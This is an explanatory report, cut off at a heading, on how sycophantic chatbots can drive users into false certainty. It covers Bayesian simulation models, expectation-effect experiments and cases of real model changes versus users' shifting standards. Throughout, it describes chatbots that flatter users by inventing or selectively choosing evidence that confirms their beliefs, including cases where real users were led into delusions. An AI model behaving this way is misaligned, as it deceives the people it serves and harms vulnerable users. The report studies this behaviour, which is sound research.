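The fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that their chatbot has or has not developed a self, so the odds are 1 to 1. The user treats each confirming message as twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false, so each message doubles the odds. After seven such messages the odds are 2⁷, or 128 to 1, a probability of 128/129, or 99.2%.

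The user has multiplied correctly but may have misjudged the strength of the evidence. If the chatbot would have agreed regardless, each message was equally likely whether the belief was true or false. The fraction is then 1, and the odds should still be even after seven messages or any other number.

### One round of the conversation

Chandra and colleagues' model concerns a single fact, H, which is either 0 or 1. In their example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The true value is always 1. The conversation runs in rounds, numbered t, and p_t(H) is the probability the user gives to each value at the start of round t. Each round has four steps:

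1. The user states an opinion, H*, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of such rounds and says that they are safe in the other 30%.
2. The bot privately draws k pieces of data, D₁ to D_k, each of which is 0 or 1. They are like the day's headlines, and a 1 is more likely if H = 1. The bot does not know H itself.
3. The bot sends a reply, ρ = (i, d), which states that item i has the value d. With probability 1 − π the bot is impartial, so it picks an item at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks the reply that will most increase the user's confidence in H*, whether or not the reply is true.
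4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

For a naive user, who assumes that the bot is always impartial, the update is:

$$p_{t+1}(H) \propto p(D_i = d \mid H)\; p_t(H)$$

The sign ∝ means the results for H = 0 and H = 1 are scaled to add up to 1. In the general version, the user interprets the reply using assumptions about the bot's behaviour, p′_bot, which can differ from its real behaviour, p_bot. The naive user assumes π = 0.

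The bot never tries to convince the user of anything in particular. If the user says in the next round that vaccines are safe after all, a sycophantic reply will support that instead.

### How often the simulated users became certain of a falsehood

In the simulations, users started at even odds and the bot drew two pieces of data per round. Each had a 3/5 chance of being 1 if H = 1 and a 2/5 chance if H = 0, so a naive user treated every reply as 1.5-to-1 evidence. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user's confidence in the falsehood ever reached 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. A naive user gets there after 12 more replies for the falsehood than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

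An impartial bot rarely caused a spiral, though the data can point the wrong way by chance. With no limit on the number of rounds, the probability works out at:

$$\left(\frac{2/5}{3/5}\right)^{12} \approx 0.008$$

Spirals were already significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. By the same method, the probability at that setting is about 3.3%, roughly four times as high. With a bot that was always sycophantic, half of the users became certain of the falsehood and the other half became certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. Chandra and colleagues attribute the split to the opinion each user expressed first, but under their settings a user has only about a 74% chance of ending up with that opinion.

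Once a user is almost certain of the falsehood, the share of replies that support it is 0.4(1 − π) + π. When π is 10%, this share is 46%, so the user would gradually return to the truth as true evidence accumulated. When π is above one in six, the share is more than half and the false belief sustains itself. The definition of a spiral counts anyone who reaches 99% certainty at any point, so the figures for 10% include users who would later recover.

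Sycophantic bots also make things up, which could be harmful even without flattery. To test this, Chandra and colleagues used a bot that invented replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. Random inventions partly cancel out, whereas sycophantic ones reinforce what the user already believes.

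### A bot that can state only truths

One possible remedy is to prevent the bot from inventing anything. Chandra and colleagues modelled a "factual" bot that can report only real data but can choose which item to report. It resembles a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but still favours replies that please the user. The table gives the probability that a reply supports the falsehood, calculated from the simulation settings.

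| Bot | After the user states the falsehood | After the user states the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 0% |
| Always sycophantic, limited to true statements | 64% | 16% |

The factual bot can support the falsehood whenever at least one of its two items does, which happens in 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of cases. In the other 36% it has to contradict the user, which is why the remedy helps. With no limit on rounds, an always-sycophantic bot would cause spirals in about 15% of conversations if it were factual, compared with 50% if it could invent items.

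But 64% is still more than half, so a false belief can sustain itself even when every headline the user reads is true. The user goes wrong by assuming that the bot chose each headline at random. In the simulations, the factual bot caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues' "informed" user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, but not how often the bot is sycophantic (π). This user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates π and H together. If the replies keep agreeing with what the user has just said, the user raises the estimate of π and gives the replies less weight.

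This reduced spirals much more than the factual bot did. PPC Land reports that the chart's scale ends at 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive users. The rates are so low because evidence that favours a falsehood by 99 to 1 is, by definition, 99 times rarer than it would be if the falsehood were true. A user who starts at even odds and understands the bot correctly will therefore become 99% certain of the falsehood in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π they consider possible.

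Within that limit, spirals were still significantly more common with a sycophantic bot than with an impartial one for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. At these rates many replies are honest, so the user cannot ignore them all, and a run of agreement could be either flattery or real evidence. From 0.6 upwards spirals became rarer, because the bot agreed so often that users realised it was flattering them.

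Combining the remedies did not remove the effect either. Informed users who talked to a factual bot had significantly more spirals than the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. These users were misled more by the factual bot than by the ones that invented data. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces. A factual bot sometimes has to disagree, which makes it look more honest.

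Real users don't necessarily respond to suspicion as the informed user does. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them, but their spirals continued.

### Certain and wrong without confirmation bias

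In the model, a simulated user with no confirmation bias can still become certain of something false. This user voices each opinion in proportion to how strongly they believe it, gives replies for and against it the same weight, and forgets nothing. The model shows that when a user reports that a chatbot has changed, the user's attitude may have had a real effect and the user may also have been biased, and that other explanations are possible. People who argue about such reports often assume that it must be one or the other.

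If the user had expressed a different opinion, the chatbot would have replied differently. Suppose H is the claim that a user's kindness has awakened a self in the chatbot. The user voices the idea, the chatbot confirms it, and the user becomes more confident. The user correctly believes that their words changed the replies, but mistakenly treats those replies as independent evidence about the chatbot, when they partly repeat what the user said. Asking the user to be more open-minded would not help, because they already weigh every reply fairly. They would need evidence that does not depend on their own statements.

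The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title could mislead, because the naive user updates perfectly but starts with a false assumption about the bot. Most of the dramatic results depend on that assumption. Chandra and colleagues regard their modelled users as an upper bound on how well people could resist sycophancy. They are an upper bound on reasoning skill but not on distrust, since a person who half-ignores everything a chatbot says reasons less well than the naive user but may be safer.

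### What the model leaves out

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* identifies the model's distance from real conditions as its biggest caveat. The model reduces complex beliefs to one yes-or-no question, and it remains open how often spirals happen to real people. The simulated user also learns about the world only through the bot. They cannot read a newspaper or ask a friend, and the simulated vaccine has no effect they could observe.

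The amount of sycophancy is also an assumption. It is set by π, the probability that the chatbot will pick whatever best supports the user, regardless of the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50% to 70% across leading models as a rough guide to π. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the same research in more detail. Models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Neither of these percentages is a measurement of π.

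The bot also has no memory of its replies, although a chatbot's own replies were the largest influence Mehta and colleagues estimated in the harmed users' logs. A model whose only driver is sycophancy may therefore miss much of what happens in long conversations.

Later models fill some of these gaps. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier work explained how users move between states with heuristic arguments and case studies. They describe conviction as a quantity that changes continuously. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial leaning, their equation becomes:

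$$\frac{dL}{dt} = aL - 2r \sinh L$$

Here L is the log-odds of the false belief, r is the strength of the user's tendency to return to uncertainty, and a is the strength of the feedback, which is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. Sinh L is close to L when L is small but grows much faster as L increases. If a is below 2r, the user settles back into uncertainty. Above 2r, any small leaning grows into a firm conviction one way or the other. When Ghosh and colleagues added outside evidence, strong enough evidence could reverse a false conviction. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) adds other people and shows that a few well-informed individuals with many contacts can stop false beliefs from spreading. Both results are theoretical, and neither shows where real users lie relative to the thresholds.

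### Tests on people

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion to Chandra and colleagues by a different route, then tested it. In their analysis, a user holds a hypothesis and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. Averaged over many users, the probability of each hypothesis does not change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is the user's initial evidence, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and 𝔼 means the average. The users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each becomes surer of the hypothesis they happened to pick.

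In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but someone might guess "numbers that go up by two". After each guess, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule. When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions on which sequences to show, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence across the group rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the sequences came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

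When the chatbot was told to praise participants but given no instructions about its examples, 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery. However, 14.1% found the rule when the examples were chosen to contradict their guesses, which was not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it when the examples were chosen to confirm them. The test also had only three rounds and used a puzzle that nobody had strong feelings about.

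*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that people replaced more of their wrong beliefs with neutral or correct ones when they used a less sycophantic chatbot than when they used a highly sycophantic one. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better without a chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that comparison and got a result that the model would not predict. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much to invest or share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none at all before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, and it made answers more accurate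 on tasks with a correct solution. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

This is probably because the other 38% of considerations included things people had not thought of. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a reply contains a single piece of data, so a sycophantic reply can leave out the other side. In the experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot raised the supporting share to 77%, and the gap no longer narrowed significantly. Sycophancy therefore had an effect in the direction the model predicts, but useful information offset it.

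The chats lasted at most four minutes, and participants received only four or five replies in each. Even if each confirming reply counts as 2-to-1 evidence, someone who starts undecided needs seven of them to pass 99% confidence.

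## Experiments on what users expect and what they then see

The simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model go wrong because they start with a false assumption about the chatbot. Real people also bring assumptions, from advertisements, news stories or friends. An expectation effect is a change in a person's judgement or behaviour caused by what they were told to expect, as when a sugar pill relieves pain. Researchers measure it by keeping a system the same and varying only how they describe it.

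### Sham AI

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues ran two online experiments in which people unscrambled words against the clock. In the first, they told one group that it would have no assistance, and another that an AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would judge their stress through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to match. There was no AI, and everyone received the same 20 puzzles in random order.

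The analysis included 255 people. Compared with the group without assistance, those who expected the AI to respond to their mistakes predicted better performance and rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. The groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles, with no significant differences.

People also perceived the kind of help they expected. The webcam group rated how well the puzzles had adapted to their stress at an average of 19.1 on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with 15.1 for the group without assistance. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as one explanation. When an easy puzzle happens to follow a mistake, the person takes it as a sign that the AI is working, and gives less weight to hard puzzles that follow mistakes.

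In the second experiment, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without. Afterwards they also rated their performance with the AI higher, but they had solved about 24 in each condition.

Participants who expected more from the AI also tended to do better with it (correlation 0.28). Kosch and colleagues count this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance, but practice could also produce the correlation. Half of the participants had the AI condition second. People who were improving with practice would have expected and achieved a higher score in the second round, whichever condition it was.

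Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. Their 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, while electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress. About half heard that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The others heard that it was unreliable and had made users perform worse and feel more stressed. Everyone did 200 rounds with the AI supposedly active and 200 with it inactive.

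The warning did little to reduce people's faith in the AI. Participants put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, averaged across their predictions and later estimates, and the description made no clear difference. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. Even those who had to pass a comprehension test on it expected to do slightly better and work faster with the AI, although they did not expect to get more answers right.

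There was also a slight difference in behaviour. Participants took 604 milliseconds to respond when they thought the AI was active and 611 when they thought it was inactive, and their accuracy was 90.1% compared with 89.4%. That is a gain of between one and two correct answers in 200, when people had estimated about 13. The evidence for even this small effect is fragile. The paper gives an effect size for response time, d_z, which is the average difference divided by how much the difference varies from person to person. With the 58 people in this analysis, it implies:

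$$t = d_z \sqrt{n} = 0.12 \times \sqrt{58} \approx 0.9$$

A difference usually counts as statistically significant when t is about 2 or more. Kloft and colleagues found a clearer effect by analysing thousands of individual responses, but their regression let people differ only in overall speed, not in how the AI label affected them.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found that false claims of AI assistance raised people's expectations of an ordinary computer mouse but did not affect how they performed with it. The 28 participants, mostly students in technical subjects, clicked on targets of different sizes and at different distances. They did this once with no claimed assistance, once with supposed "predictive AI" and once with an AI that supposedly read signals from their body. The mouse worked the same way each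 time.

On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.6 without AI to about 5.6 with either kind of AI. Actual performance hardly changed. Participants missed 8% to 9% of targets in every condition, and a combined measure of speed and accuracy stayed between 5.5 and 5.6 bits per second. Their later ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly either. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues reported.

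In interviews afterwards, however, most participants said they had noticed some AI support. They described the predictive version as smoother and faster, and one was pleased that it didn't require such large hand movements. Nobody suspected they were being deceived. Forum posts about chatbots are more like these interviews than like the questionnaires or the click data, so users can sincerely and vividly describe a difference even when nothing in the system has changed.

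### One chatbot with three introductions

The puzzles and the mouse could not respond to what people believed about them. A chatbot can, if the belief changes what they type.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 310 people to talk with an AI mental health companion for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They randomly assigned each person one of three introductions, which described the AI as caring about the user, as having no motives, or as manipulative. Of the participants, 160 talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

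MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who were told the AI was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), grouped by the introduction people received.

| Statement | GPT-3: caring | GPT-3: no motives | GPT-3: manipulative | ELIZA: caring | ELIZA: no motives | ELIZA: manipulative |
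|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| The AI is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

For GPT-3, the introduction had a statistically significant effect on all four ratings. Participants who were told the chatbot was caring rated its empathy more than a point higher than those who were told it had no motives. Describing it as manipulative mainly lowered trust. Because the researchers assigned the introductions at random, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain these results.

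For ELIZA, none of the four ratings differed significantly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that a description has more influence when the AI is more sophisticated. ELIZA was also so repetitive that hardly anyone would have recommended it, however it was introduced. People who heard that ELIZA was caring were the most frustrated, at 14.4 out of 20, compared with 11.4 for those who heard it was manipulative. This difference was one of 22 comparisons, so it may be due to chance, but an obviously false promise could plausibly make a poor chatbot more annoying.

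### Users' words and the chatbot's replies

The researchers also used two programs, VADER and TextBlob, to score how positive or negative each message was. According to both programs, when users thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, their messages and the chatbot's replies both became more negative as the conversation went on. In conversations with ELIZA, users' messages and the chatbot's replies did not both become more negative.

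MIT News reported that conversations also became more positive if users believed the AI was empathetic, but the figures in the paper's supplement are less clear. The chatbot's replies became slightly more positive when scored with TextBlob (p = 0.04), but the trend was not quite significant with VADER (p = 0.06). The users' messages showed no significant trend on either measure. Users who believed the AI cared may have been warmer from their first message, which a measure of change over time would not detect.

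The evidence for the negative half of the loop is also limited. The supplement's averages for people who saw the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative are all multiples of one sixteenth, which implies that the group had only 16 people. About a third of the 160 GPT-3 users received the manipulative introduction, and 44% of that third would be about 23 people. The estimated decline was also small, only about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 even over 50 messages.

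These groups are also based on what people said they believed after the conversation, rather than on the introduction they received. Some people may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation went badly. Comparing the trends between the randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem.

Still, the proposed loop matters more for judging users' reports than any other expectation effect in this section. If a user's belief about the model changes what they write, and this changes the model's replies, then the belief partly produces the evidence for it.

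Suppose one user thinks a chatbot cares about them and tells it about a lonely week. Another thinks the chatbot is manipulative and asks what it is trying to get out of them. The chatbot is likely to sympathise with the first user and give the second a denial that may sound evasive. Each user then has a real transcript that seems to confirm their belief. As in the simulated belief spirals, neither transcript is independent evidence.

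Blind raters cannot remove this effect. The chatbot was in fact warmer to the first user, so the raters would probably agree that it was. Their agreement would show that the user had not just imagined the difference, but it would not show that the chatbot had a caring motive.

Two further tests could separate a change in the replies from a change in how people read them. Researchers could give the transcripts from all three groups to people who did not know which introduction the user had seen. If these readers found the chatbot more empathetic in the caring group, the introduction must have changed the conversations. Researchers could also show everyone the same transcript but vary the introduction before it, so that any difference in ratings would come from how people read it.

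### Oversold and undersold models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether a model's description changes the quality of what people produce with it. They used three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models, and ranked the models in each family from weakest to strongest. Before starting, each of the 162 participants saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described either the model they were about to use or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

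The researchers paired every real model with every description in its family, with nine people in each of the 18 combinations. The model was oversold to 54 people, undersold to 54 and described accurately to 54. Everyone did three tasks with the model's help, in the same order: trying to recreate a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

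Before using the model, people in the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 5.33 in the group given an accurate description and 4.79 in the undersold group. The unflattering description lowered ratings more than the flattering one raised them, whereas Kloft and colleagues' warning had hardly any effect. A low score beside a familiar product name may be more convincing than a general statement that an AI performs badly.

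After the tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group. With the real model held constant, ratings fell further the more the page had exaggerated. Morabito and colleagues conclude that experience narrowed the gap but did not close it, though they report no statistical test of the remaining gap.

The groups also worked differently, most clearly on the task with initials. People in the oversold group sent more messages, and their messages were shorter and closer together. Those in the undersold group wrote longer messages and more often built on the model's suggestions. Their final phrases were less like the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 in the oversold group.

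The description may not have caused all of this. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group had the weakest models, and 36 of the 54 in the undersold group had the strongest. Someone whose model keeps producing bad jokes may send "try again" many times, whatever the introductory page claimed. When the researchers compared working styles, they did not adjust for which model people actually used. They could do so by comparing the 54 people who used a middle-ranked model, since 18 of them saw each description.

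The analysis of quality did account for both real capability and the description people saw. GPT-5 scored the finished work without knowing which description people had seen. Each step up in real capability raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

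The quality of the work therefore clearly depended on the real model, but it is less certain that the description had no effect. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the description's effect of roughly −0.11 to 0.39, which is consistent with a moderate benefit from overselling. The scores were also imprecise, as GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better.

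### What changed people's impressions

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. They converted every measure to units of standard deviation and tested one predictor at a time, so each coefficient is the same as a correlation.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
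| Gain in confidence about doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The coefficients for quality are not significant, while the other four have p-values below 0.001. The largest is 0.50, so meeting expectations accounts for about 25% (0.50 squared) of the variation in how ratings of intelligence changed.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured expectations, impressions and quality. People who enjoyed the session might for that reason say that the model had met their expectations, that they felt more confident and that it was intelligent. A separate and rather noisy judge rated quality, and the noise would weaken its correlation with any other measure. Morabito and colleagues reply that people rated expectations after each task, on a different scale from the final impressions. This makes a correlation between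 the two less automatic, but the same people still gave both ratings in the same session.

The researchers also argue that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. Their results show why a person's changed opinion of a model is weak evidence that its work has improved or worsened, but they don't establish that expectations matter that much. A model can disappoint someone simply because its maker promised too much. Hiding the model's name from raters would remove the influence of its reputation, but their standards could still rise over time.

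### Tone, style and quality

The results of Pataranutaporn and colleagues are compatible with those of Morabito and colleagues. A user's expectations can change the tone of a conversation, and perhaps how the user gives instructions, without changing the quality of the finished work. For example, a job application can turn out equally good after ten curt messages or four friendly ones, because the model writes most of it either way. The experiments on politeness are consistent with this, since tone often changed the length of the replies more than their accuracy.

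How far style can be separated from quality depends on the task. Morabito and colleagues point out that when people have to decide whether to accept a system's advice, their trust in the system affects whether they get the right answer. A conversation about loneliness has no product apart from the exchange itself, so a colder tone may make the chatbot worse at what the user wants from it. Most users who report that a model behaves differently with them are describing conversations of this kind.

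The researchers did not measure whether a description makes a chatbot more sycophantic, more likely to claim an inner life or quicker to leave its usual persona, all of which matter for those reports. They also did not tell people that a model opens up to users who treat it kindly, which many users expect. To test the effect of this expectation, researchers could give that description to half of a group, let everyone talk freely to the same frozen model, and have blind raters count the claims of feeling in its replies.

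The studies also covered only single sessions, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues leave long-term effects to later research. In a product with stored memory, an expectation that shaped the first conversation could still affect later replies after the user no longer holds it.

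## Telling a changed model from a changed judge

A user who says a chatbot has changed is comparing today's replies with a memory of earlier ones. The replies, the user's standards, or both may have changed. Sometimes the developer's records show which.

### Complaints that proved right

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a limit on reply length to the system prompt, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had undone all three changes by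 20 April.

These changes were to the model's settings and context, not its weights, and they did not affect developers who used the same models through the API. Because each change reached different users at different times, the complaints looked inconsistent, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's replies worse.

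A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced new versions of two models in ChatGPT, while the company's coding agent, Codex, kept the July versions under the same names. The repeated delusion audit described earlier probably detected a similar change in GPT-5.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that replies to health questions became about 12% shorter and that factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. Plus and Pro subscribers get this model only after they use up their allowance of GPT-6 messages, so the replies they receive can become shorter partway through the day, regardless of how they treat the chatbot.

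### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One of their tests was to ask the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, which half of them were. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

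The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but only about 4 in June, just enough for a yes or no. The June version called almost every number composite (not prime), so it got about half of them right.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a change in behaviour need not mean a loss of ability. Developers regularly adjust how a model responds, and this can suppress an ability without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the first version of the paper, which had tested only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

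The revised paper seems to answer this objection, because half of its numbers are composite and the March version still scored 84%. But the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called these numbers composite and all others prime would score:

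$$\frac{500 + 0.67 \times 500}{1{,}000} \approx 84\%$$

This matches the March result, although it does not prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule. In the published examples, the March version correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175 as primes but wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. GPT-4 may therefore have lost little real ability to test for primes.

Users can still suffer from a change in behaviour. In March, telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that users will find little comfort in hearing that the ability still exists but now requires a different prompt.

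### A million blind votes on unchanged models

Users would also report a decline if the model stayed the same and they became harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this effect in votes on Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad" before the site reveals the models' names.

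The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen. Each model was either a dated version that its company publishes as fixed or a model with published weights.

In their account, a voter judges the quality of each answer, q_A and q_B, and has a minimum acceptable quality, r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when:

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

If voters' standards rise, r increases and more votes go to "both are bad". Which answer a voter prefers does not depend on r, so the ranking of the models should stay much the same. To measure the trend, the researchers compared votes only within the same pair of models:

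$$p(\text{both bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months}$$

Here α_pair is the pair's own baseline and β is the monthly change, estimated at 1.71 percentage points with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.18. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

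The ranking held steady in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. Among votes for one answer over the other, the share going to the stronger model changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). That share fell in the first months of the data, which begin in May 2023, but few people were voting then and only a small set of early models was available.

Models across the whole site improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet 20.6% of all votes in August 2024 were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

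Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether something other than the voters' standards could explain the trend. The table gives the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes under their main checks. All of the rises are statistically significant.

| Possible cause | Check | Rise in points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusting for language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
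| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Only trends between changes to the page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Turnover of voters | Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Turnover of voters | Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

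The trend remained when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, so it did not come only from harsher people joining the site. New voters were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. This suggests that people had already raised their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better models.

These comparisons are less reliable than they appear because the log identifies voters by network address, which several people in a home or office may share. Some of the rise for the "same voter" could come from different people using the same connection.

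Harder prompts are also difficult to rule out as an explanation, because the log contains no prompt text. The researchers relied on labels and measurements such as language, length and seven difficulty tags assigned by a language model. These controls accounted for only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so they may have missed important differences between prompts.

The researchers also found a significant rise in 17 of 18 frequently judged models. When they subtracted the monthly changes in other models' pairs, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points. Separate, unannounced changes to each model are therefore an unlikely explanation, but harder prompts could affect all the models at once. Asking people to rate the same saved answers several months apart would keep the prompts and answers constant.

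The votes end in August 2024, come from people interested in comparing models, and do not show whether voters had higher standards or were reading more closely. But they show that a growing number of complaints does not alone establish that a model has declined. Rising standards can make a persona that impressed a user in spring seem flat by autumn, but they cannot explain why a model seems to become warmer or more thoughtful.

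### People who could not spot a switch

People can also report a change that did not happen. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested this with face-recognition models rather than chatbots. In the study, 252 people each did eight searches for matches to portraits from the American Civil War, and software randomly chose an older or newer model for each search. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one.

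Participants could see the number of results, which averaged 378 for the older model and 20 for the newer one. Yet they were right in only 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57.0% of cases where the model had changed and 61.6% where it had not, so their reports were no evidence of a change.

Participants relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed, but most searches used a different portrait, and some portraits are harder to match than others. Chatbot users face a similar problem when they compare answers to different questions on different days. On average, participants rated the newer model as more accurate, without knowing which one they were using. Combining many ratings can reveal a difference that individuals don't recognise as a switch.

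Software can make such comparisons on a larger scale. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets. The researchers could tell the models apart by comparing simple features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary.

### Comparing a model with itself

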